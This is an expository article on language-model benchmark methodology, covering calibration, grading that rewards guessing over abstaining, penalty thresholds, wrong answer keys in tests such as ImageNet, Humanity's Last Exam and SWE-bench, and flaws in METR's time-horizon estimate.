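Some language-model benchmarks report calibration next to accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, reports both for each model. Its calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. On such a test, a high calibration error mostly means that the model is confident and usually wrong. A model that always states 90% confidence has an error of 0.80 if it gets 10% of the answers right and 0.30 if it gets 60% right, so the error can fall greatly even though the model's stated confidence still doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

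The ECE of the BigMath model trained for correctness alone depended strongly on question difficulty. Its average stated confidence was about 99% on easy, medium and hard questions alike, but its ECE was 0.04 on the easy ones, 0.24 on the medium ones and 0.66 on the hard ones. On the easy questions, its ECE was lower than that of the model trained with correctness plus the Brier score, which was 0.09. To measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, evaluators can use the AUC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Over all the BigMath questions, the AUC was 0.53 for the model trained for correctness alone, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, and 0.82 for the one trained with the Brier score as well.

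## Exam-style grading and models that say "I don't know"

Most language-model benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, regardless of the model's confidence, so "I don't know" scores the same as an error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this binary grading helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence, a fault called hallucination. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

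Under exam-style grading, an answer with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so guessing has a better expected score whenever p is above zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing gets about 25% by guessing at random. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

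Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, but only 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a hallucination. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and some tests reward abstention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, mentions a test of social bias in which the right answer is often that nobody can tell.

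### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model has higher accuracy. For every 100 questions, it abstained about 51 fewer times than the newer one, and gave 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. OpenAI's own guidelines for its models say that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, but accuracy counts only the 2 extra right answers.

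This can hide which model knows more. Suppose model A knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 60, getting 10% of those right. Model B knows 45 and abstains on the other 55.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 46 | 45 |
| Wrong answers | 54 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 46 | 45 |
| Score with one point off per error | −8 | 45 |

Model B can answer more questions without guessing than Model A and makes no errors, yet its accuracy is lower. A penalty of only 1/54 of a point per error would erase Model A's lead. If both models guessed, B would score about 50.5, and accuracy would rank them correctly.

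The same thing happened with the two real models when Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA for their 2026 article. With no instructions about grading, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini answered 16.0%. The researchers then added a note to each question saying that only right answers would count and that the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and it took the lead, 21.8% to 20.2%. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, but its error rate rose by 55.9 points. Only about 9% of the added answers were right, so abstaining had been sensible for most purposes.

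### The penalty for a given threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores 0. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when p is above L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold. Net benefit, a measure for medical risk models, uses the same ratio to weigh needless treatments against cases caught.

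A grader can get the same ranking by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error. Ravikumar points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) that any three rewards for a right answer, an abstention and an error rank models the same way as some single threshold, provided that a right answer earns the most and an error earns no more than an abstention. Choosing the penalty therefore means choosing how sure a model should be before it answers. The engineer C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970, and some human exams have long worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

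### Why the question must state the penalty

Examiners tell students when wrong answers lose marks, but most earlier language-model tests with such penalties did not include them in the model's instructions. Suppose a model is certain of 40 answers, has a 60% chance of being right on each of another 30, and a 20% chance on each of the last 30. Its score depends on which questions it attempts.

| Policy | No penalty | 1 point per error | 3 points per error |
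|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 64 | 28 | −44 |
| Answer the 70 likeliest | 58 | 46 | 22 |
| Answer only the certain 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Each policy is best for one penalty, although the model's knowledge is the same throughout. If the question does not state the penalty, the developer has to guess which column the evaluator will use. Kalai and colleagues conclude that no model can be best in general under these conditions unless it is always right. Stating the penalty lets one model change its policy and get the best score in every column. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding an instruction to each question, for example to answer only when more than 75% confident because an error loses 3 points. Evaluators can then check whether the model makes fewer errors as the stated threshold rises.

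Users need different thresholds. Someone trying to remember the title of a film can check a suggestion in seconds, while someone asking how many people a lift can carry needs a reliable answer. A benchmark with one hidden penalty ranks models for only one of these users. Ravikumar recommends publishing the ranking at a range of thresholds, so that readers can find the one that fits how serious an error would be for them.

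In ordinary use, people rarely tell a model what threshold they want. Kalai and colleagues accept this as an advantage of tests without stated penalties, which show what a model does by default. Another option is for the model to state its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. Suppose evaluators give t points for an abstention and weight every threshold from 0 to 1 equally. If each user accepts answers whose stated confidence q is above their own threshold, the average score is

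q + (1 − q²)/2 for a right answer and (1 − q²)/2 for a wrong one.

This equals half of 1 + y − (y − q)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from a constant and a factor of one half, it is the reward that Damani and colleagues used in training, correctness minus the Brier penalty. That reward therefore suits a developer whose users have many different thresholds.

### Silence, timidity and useful guesses

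When wrong answers are penalized, a model can raise its score by declining to answer. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024 with such a penalty, and a system that never answered outscored all of them. The table shows four of the models.

| System | No answer | Right | Wrong | Score, 1 point per error | Score, 2 points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
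| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Never answering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A model scores higher than one that never answers only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the threshold. The best of the eight, o1-preview, was right on 47% of its attempts, just below the 50% threshold for a one-point penalty. A user who acted on every answer, and for whom each error did as much harm as a correct answer did good, would have been better off with a model that never answered. But a score of zero doesn't show how much a system knows, so Ravikumar wants leaderboards to report abstention rates as well.

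Penalties can also reward a model for attempting few questions. With 2 points off per error, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first among the eight models, although only 23% of its attempts were right, because it attempted the fewest questions and so lost the fewest points. A developer choosing a model to build on would be wrong to prefer it to o1-preview. This is a fair objection to hidden penalties, but it is weaker when the question states the penalty, because a knowledgeable model can then withhold its weaker answers. The experiments below test whether models do this.

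Safety refusals should be counted separately from abstentions due to ignorance, because a model may refuse a dangerous request that it could easily answer. A model may also abstain more often in some languages than in others. Ravikumar considers this appropriate if the model knows less in those languages, but not if it abstains more on questions of equal difficulty. Ravikumar recommends comparing groups on both how often the model abstains and how accurate it is when it answers.

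Accuracy is still a legitimate measure. A wrong answer does little harm when it is easy to check. If automatic tests will reject a faulty software repair, a programmer may well prefer an attempt to an abstention, and the right threshold is then close to zero. Asking every model to guess also makes it fairer to compare what they know. In the 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% on SimpleQA without instructions and 46% when told to guess, so the usual score had understated what it knew. Kalai and colleagues would keep accuracy as the case with no penalty for wrong answers, as long as the question tells the model to guess.

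### Experiments with the incentive

The 2026 article also tested whether grading affects the case for a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives average scores per question on SimpleQA without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, grading not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | 1 point per error, stated |
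|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Adopting the safeguard would lower a developer's score with all four models under ordinary accuracy and raise it with all four under a stated penalty. The middle column is weaker evidence because it tests a different technique. A model told to guess cannot abstain, so the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead.

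Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the safeguard. With one point off per error, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they were still answering too often.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how models respond to such instructions. They asked GPT-5 mini about obscure facts from the PopQA test and, after every abstention, made it give its best guess to see whether the abstention was warranted. When the prompt merely told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 29%. It withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53% of those that would have been right. A small open model, Llama 3 8B, stopped answering almost entirely.

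They then announced different payoffs in the prompt. The fourth column below follows from the payoffs, and the last two show what GPT-5 mini did.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 78% | 68% |

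Making the penalty for errors a hundred times larger had almost no effect, although the model should then have answered only when nearly certain. Raising the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect, but the model still answered many questions when even a correct answer would score less than abstaining. In theory, a penalty for errors and a reward for abstaining are interchangeable, but this model responded to them differently. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with both wordings in a small check, so the difference may depend on the point values or the rest of the prompt.

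Training can change behaviour more than a prompt does. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response 1 point if a checking model found nothing in it that contradicted documents from the web, and 0 otherwise, so an abstention earned as much as a right answer. On short questions where the prompt allowed "I don't know", this training cut the share of wrong answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 60.6% to 27.6% of questions. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the prompt asked for a best guess, so the training had mostly changed when the model answered rather than its ability to answer correctly.

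This reward is the opposite extreme from binary grading. It amounts to a threshold of 100%, so a model can get full marks by never answering. Chen and colleagues guarded against that by penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and by stopping training if its score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%. Those safeguards, not the reward, determined how often the model still answered.

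### Who has adopted penalties

A few benchmarks and developers have begun to count errors separately. Ravikumar describes AA-Omniscience, a 2025 knowledge index that subtracts one point for each error. Only 3 of 36 models scored above zero on it. The FACTS leaderboard reports how often models hedge alongside their accuracy. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues consider this score arguably better than accuracy, but note that its 50% threshold will not suit every question.

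OpenAI argues that separate tests of this kind will have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing, and that the main benchmarks must change. The experiments support part of this claim by showing that accuracy can penalise a useful safeguard. They do not measure how much benchmark scores influence developers, who also have other reasons to reduce errors. OpenAI itself released a newer model that abstained more and scored lower on SimpleQA than its predecessor. Ravikumar acknowledges that training for honesty has improved abstention without benchmark reform, but cites a study of 20 datasets in which training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average.

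Changing the main benchmarks would also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Ravikumar suggests publishing both kinds of score during the transition, and correcting the answer keys first, because with a one-point penalty a model loses two points instead of one when the key marks its right answer as wrong.

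## Benchmarks with wrong answer keys

A sound grading rule can still rank models wrongly if the answer key contains errors. On a question where the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point, and a model that gives the key's incorrect answer gets it.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 60 of them. The better model answers 95% of the 940 sound questions correctly, which earns 893 points, and matches 3 of the key's wrong answers, for a total of 896. The weaker model answers 91% of the sound questions correctly (855 points) but matches 45 of the wrong answers, for a total of 900. With a correct key, the better model would win by at least 23 points. A perfect model would score 940, while a model that made 47 mistakes on the sound questions but shared all 60 of the key's errors would score 953.

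Let m be the share of questions with wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and w the share of wrong keys it matches. Its score is

(1 − m)a + mw.

With 6% of keys wrong, a model must lead by about 16 points in w to offset each point of accuracy it trails by on the sound questions. The weaker model above trails by 4 points, so it must lead by about 63 points in w. It leads by 70, so it scores higher.

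Random errors in an answer key do not, on average, change which of two models scores higher. Suppose each question has four options, a wrong key is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options, and a model has the same accuracy, a, on questions with wrong keys as on the others. The model then matches a wrong key (1 − a)/3 of the time, and its expected score rises with a as long as fewer than three quarters of the keys are wrong. If 6% of the keys are wrong, the expected gap between two models shrinks by 8%, but the better model still has the higher expected score. A reversal requires the key's errors and the model's errors to have a common source, such as a popular misconception, training labels from the same annotators, or a copy of the key in the training data.

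Wrong keys matter more as models improve. If a model matches none of the 60 wrong keys, they account for 11% of its lost points when it answers half of the sound questions correctly, 56% when it answers 95% correctly, and 86% when it answers 99% correctly. At high accuracy, the best models also tend to score similarly on the sound questions, so a small difference in w is enough to change their order.

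### Ten test sets in 2021

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten common test sets for wrong labels. They used a model's predictions to flag doubtful items and showed each to five paid online workers. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the original label. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, which have millions of items, they checked a sample of the flagged items and scaled up the result.

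| Test set | Content | Flagged items checked | Errors confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos, 10 classes | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos of objects | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photos, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
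| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody had checked the unflagged items. When experts later reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photos, they found problems with 16% of them, mostly that more than one label fitted. That puts ImageNet's error rate closer to 20%.

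Correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged on the full test. The ranking changed drastically only when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models on the 1,428 photos for which the workers had agreed on a different label. Switching from the old labels to the new ones on these photos moved NASNet, a large network, from first to 29th and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger networks are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes, and that designers had chosen newer networks for their scores on the uncorrected test.

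Part of the swing comes from how the researchers chose the photos. Each photo has a new label that differs from its old one, so a model that matches the old label must miss the new one. The new labels were also suggestions from ResNet-50, one of the models being compared. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second and is a close relative of ResNet-18.

By the corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 on a full test only when mislabelled photos make up 9% of it, compared with 2.9% in the real test. Reaching 9% means discarding about 70% of the correctly labelled photos. Northcutt and colleagues found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, but it depends on only 18 relabelled photos. Their warning applies mainly to companies whose own test data have a much higher share of wrong labels than ImageNet.

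### Knowledge, mathematics and physics

Language-model benchmarks have the same problem. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in which Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions contain errors, rising to 57% in virology. If every error made the answer key wrong, a model that knew all the answers would score about 93.5%, and abstaining on the faulty questions would not raise its score.

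Wrong answer keys can also hide real weaknesses. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous labels. On the cleaned versions, the leading models of the time still failed some primary-school arithmetic problems. Developers who expect a few per cent of the questions to be faulty can easily mistake such failures for errors in the test.

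In physics, by contrast, the tests caused almost all the apparent failures. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that auditors examined 152 failures on three public benchmarks and blamed the model for only four. Automatic graders that applied fixed rules to the answers caused most of the faults on two benchmarks. After the auditors removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, scores rose by an average of 46 percentage points, to between 85% and 95%.

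The same audit covered the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On the corrected version, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 47.0% to 75.7%. Their order stayed the same, but Sol's lead grew from 0.3 points to 3, a difference between the models that the faulty version had hidden.

### Humanity's Last Exam

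*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that kept a question only if leading models failed it. This filter concentrates wrong keys, because models are very likely to fail a question whose key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong keys, which the models never match, and the models get 80% of the sound questions right. Of every 100 submissions, the filter keeps 5 with wrong keys and 19 sound ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Human review was a weak safeguard because reviewers had a limit of five minutes per question.

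FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature and judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The organisers' own review found that experts disputed 15.4% of answers across the exam and 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% in those subjects if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed. Much of the gap between the two reviews may therefore come from how strictly each defined an error.

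In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Many of the repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The table gives each model's accuracy on the questions without images, before and after the repairs. Its last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

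| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
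| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Over the whole exam, the repairs broke one tie but did not otherwise change the models' ranking. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. Some gaps also shifted by several points. DeepSeek trailed Qwen by 5.1 points on the original exam and by 1.8 on the repaired one. Shifts of that size would reorder models that started closer together.

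The repaired questions were also easier for the models than the rest. Grok got 43% of them right, but the figures imply that it got only about 24% of the unchanged questions right. The filter would produce this gap, since it admits ordinary questions if their keys are wrong. The gap may also arise because the repair team consulted models' answers when drafting corrections, although human experts made the final decisions. The team works at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen gained no more than most of its rivals.

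Wrong keys also distort calibration scores, because a confident right answer counts as a confident mistake. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

In coding benchmarks, automatic tests serve as the answer key. SWE-bench gives a model a description of a real software bug and runs hidden tests on its fix. The original programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

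OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they judged 82 of them (59.4%) so flawed that they were extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 49 cases, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

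Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If the other 418 are sound, a model that solves every solvable problem would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which put it 2.7 points below that limit.

A model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter, recalled from the software's release notes, that the tests required but the problem description did not mention. Those 31 problems could add up to 6.2 percentage points to a score, about as much as the six months of progress. Like the 45 matched keys in the first example, these points reward familiarity with the answer key. OpenAI also found that its own, Anthropic's and Google's models could reproduce some of the repairs or problem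 texts from memory. It stopped reporting the benchmark and did not publish a corrected ranking, so the effect on the order of models is unknown, and some of the small gaps between the top models are noise in any case.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers found 249.

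If every broken task were impossible, the highest possible score would be 73% by the first count and 66% by the second. The best model had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, so at least 56 of its passes by the first count, or 105 by the second, were on broken tasks. It could have passed some of these from memory and others because their tests were too lenient. The engineers found that an incomplete repair could pass the tests for 9.4% of all tasks.

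### Choosing which items to check

Auditors save time by checking only the questions that a strong model fails, but this biases the repair. Each correction either raises that model's score or leaves it unchanged, and the auditors never find the wrong keys that the model matched. In the 1,000-question example, suppose each model gives the true answer whenever it doesn't match a wrong key, and the 3 wrong keys that the better model matches are among the weaker model's 45.

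| Keys corrected | Better model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 896 | 900 |
| The 15 that the weaker model failed | 911 | 915 |
| The 57 that the better model failed | 953 | 873 |
| All 60 | 950 | 870 |

The weaker model scores higher on the original key, so auditors would probably start with its failures. They would correct 15 keys and both scores would rise, but the weaker model would still lead. If they started with the better model's failures instead, the ranking would be correct, but both models would keep 3 undeserved points.

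The audit of SWE-bench Verified has this weakness, because it left out the 362 problems that o3 usually solved and so missed any lenient tests among them. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro covered all the tasks, which may be why that audit found so many lenient tests. Auditors can estimate how much they have missed by checking a random sample of the remaining items, as Northcutt and colleagues did with the unflagged photos.

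Agreement between the parts of a benchmark is a poor substitute for such checks. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined nine benchmarks in which a model applies a written policy to a case and found that several parts can repeat the same error. Some graders rejected decisions that the policy supported and accepted incomplete ones. Correcting the reference answers and graders changed the measured differences between models, even though the models' responses stayed the same.

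Deleting bad questions is easier than repairing them, but it changes what the test covers. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses an audit of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks by Balepur and colleagues. Removing badly written questions changed the ranking of models more than removing the same number at random, so the shorter test doesn't fully explain the change, though the subject or difficulty of the deleted questions could. When language models instead rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the share with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had new flaws.

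Evaluators need to rerun older models after a benchmark is repaired. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) changed the wording or answers of 56 tasks, 8% of a benchmark for AI agents that do office work, and also corrected some of the grading. GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%. Comparing a new model's score on the repaired benchmark with GPT-4's old score would therefore overstate the new model's improvement by eight points.

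## METR's time horizon

A benchmark with a correct answer key can still rank models wrongly if the formula that combines the results is flawed. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a formula that expresses a model's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On the set of tasks that METR used for most of 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has one of about 12 hours.

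The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From task results to a horizon

The suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people between a second and 30 hours. Training a simple classifier, for example, takes about 45 minutes. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and used an expert's estimate. Each model attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or fail.

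For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success p on a task that takes people a time t:

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The chance is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the chance of success is q gives

h(1/q − 1)^(1/β),

so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). With a steep curve the two horizons are close together, and with a shallow one they are far apart.

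METR chooses h and β to maximise the weighted log-likelihood

Σ wᵢ[Sᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − Sᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)],

where Sᵢ is the share of attempts at task i that passed and pᵢ is the predicted chance. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and the weight wᵢ is 1 divided by the square root of the family's size, which limits the influence of large families. This sum is the logarithmic score again, so METR chooses its curves with a proper rule. But propriety concerns the predicted chances, and offers no guarantee about a horizon calculated from them.

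### A better record with a shorter horizon

METR found the fault itself. Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, and kept its other results the same. The altered results are at least as good on every task, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours.

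Under the formula, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/β), so each curve's slope β is ln 4 divided by the natural logarithm of that ratio. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for the real model, which gives a slope of ln 4/ln(720/70), or about 0.6. For the altered record, the slope is ln 4/ln(540/120), or about 0.9. The predicted chances in the table follow from these values.

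| | Real results | Every task under 15 minutes passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% horizon | 70 minutes | About 2 hours |
| Slope β | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Predicted success, 1-minute task | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| Predicted success, 1-hour task | 81% | 88% |
| Predicted success, 16-hour task | 46% | 37% |

The predicted success on 16-hour tasks fell by 9 points, although the results on those tasks were the same, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds a penalty of ln 1,000, or 6.9, ten times the penalty for a failure on a task with an even chance. Strong models still sometimes fail easy tasks, so the best fit is a shallow curve that avoids predicting near-certain success on short tasks. A shallow curve also falls slowly at long task lengths, where the suite has few tasks to constrain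 it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without the easy failures, the best fit is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

The same effect appears in an example with only two task lengths, where the curve can match both success rates exactly. Suppose a model passes 90% of 4-minute tasks and 60% of 4-hour tasks. The slope is 0.44 and the 50% horizon is 10.1 hours. If the model improves to 99% on the short tasks but stays at 60% on the long ones, the slope rises to 1.02 and the 50% horizon falls to 5.9 hours. The 80% horizon, however, rises from 26 to 92 minutes. Both 50% horizons are extrapolations, since no task takes longer than 4 hours.

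The reversal comes from how the time horizon is estimated, not from the concept itself. If a model's true chance of success is at least as high as another's at every task length, its true horizon can't be shorter. Passing more short tasks should not change Opus 4.6's true 50% horizon. Barry thinks that failures on easy tasks push the estimate up. If so, 9 hours is closer to the truth, and the estimate from the model's real results is too high. That would explain the reversal but not remove it, because a rival with an estimated horizon of 10 hours would still rank below the real Opus 4.6 and above the improved version.

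A separate mistake had made the curves even shallower. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software regularised the fit by subtracting a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood, which pulled every slope towards zero. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models, raised those of strong ones and generally lowered 80% horizons. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Before the correction, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about 14.5 hours.

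### Why a fixed slope prevents the fall

Let xᵢ be the logarithm of task i's length, and let α = β ln h, so that the log-odds of success are α − βxᵢ. At the best fit, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to α is zero, which gives

Σ wᵢpᵢ = Σ wᵢSᵢ.

The weighted number of predicted successes must therefore equal the weighted number of observed successes. Suppose the slope β is fixed. If the model passes a task it used to fail, the observed number rises. Every pᵢ increases with α, so α must rise to keep the two equal, and the horizon e^(α/β) rises with it. The horizon is therefore monotone under item-by-item dominance when the slope is fixed.

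If the slope is free, its derivative must be zero too, which adds a second condition:

Σ wᵢxᵢpᵢ = Σ wᵢxᵢSᵢ.

The predicted successes must now match the observed ones in both number and average log task length. New successes on short tasks raise the number and lower the average. The fitted curve gets steeper to match both, and it may then reach 50% at a shorter task length.

Differentiating the two conditions shows when that happens. Let m and s² be the mean and variance of log task length, with each task weighted by wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so that tasks with uncertain outcomes count most. A small improvement on a task of log length x shortens a horizon of log length z if

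(z − m)(m − x) > s².

Improving on a task can lower the horizon only if the task and the horizon are on opposite sides of m, and far enough from it. The 50% horizon of a mid-range model is close to m, so improvements on easy tasks lower it little, if at all. The horizon of Opus 4.6 was near the top of the suite, above most tasks. This fits Barry's finding that the alteration substantially lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 but for no other model.

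METR has tried a version that estimates one shared slope from all models' results. A change in one model's results can then shift that slope, and therefore every model's horizon. But among models that have attempted the same tasks, the one with more weighted successes has the longer horizon, whatever the slope.

A fixed slope can still give a poor estimate. In the two-length example, if the slope stayed at 0.44 when the model improved on 4-minute tasks, its horizon would rise from 10.1 hours to 19.5. The improved model would correctly rank higher, but so large an increase would be hard to defend when it was no better at 4-hour tasks.

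### Gains on hard tasks

The condition also works in the other direction. An 80% horizon is usually below m, so an improvement on long tasks can shorten it. The curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot be fitted separately. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) warned of this effect in January, two months before the test on Opus 4.6.

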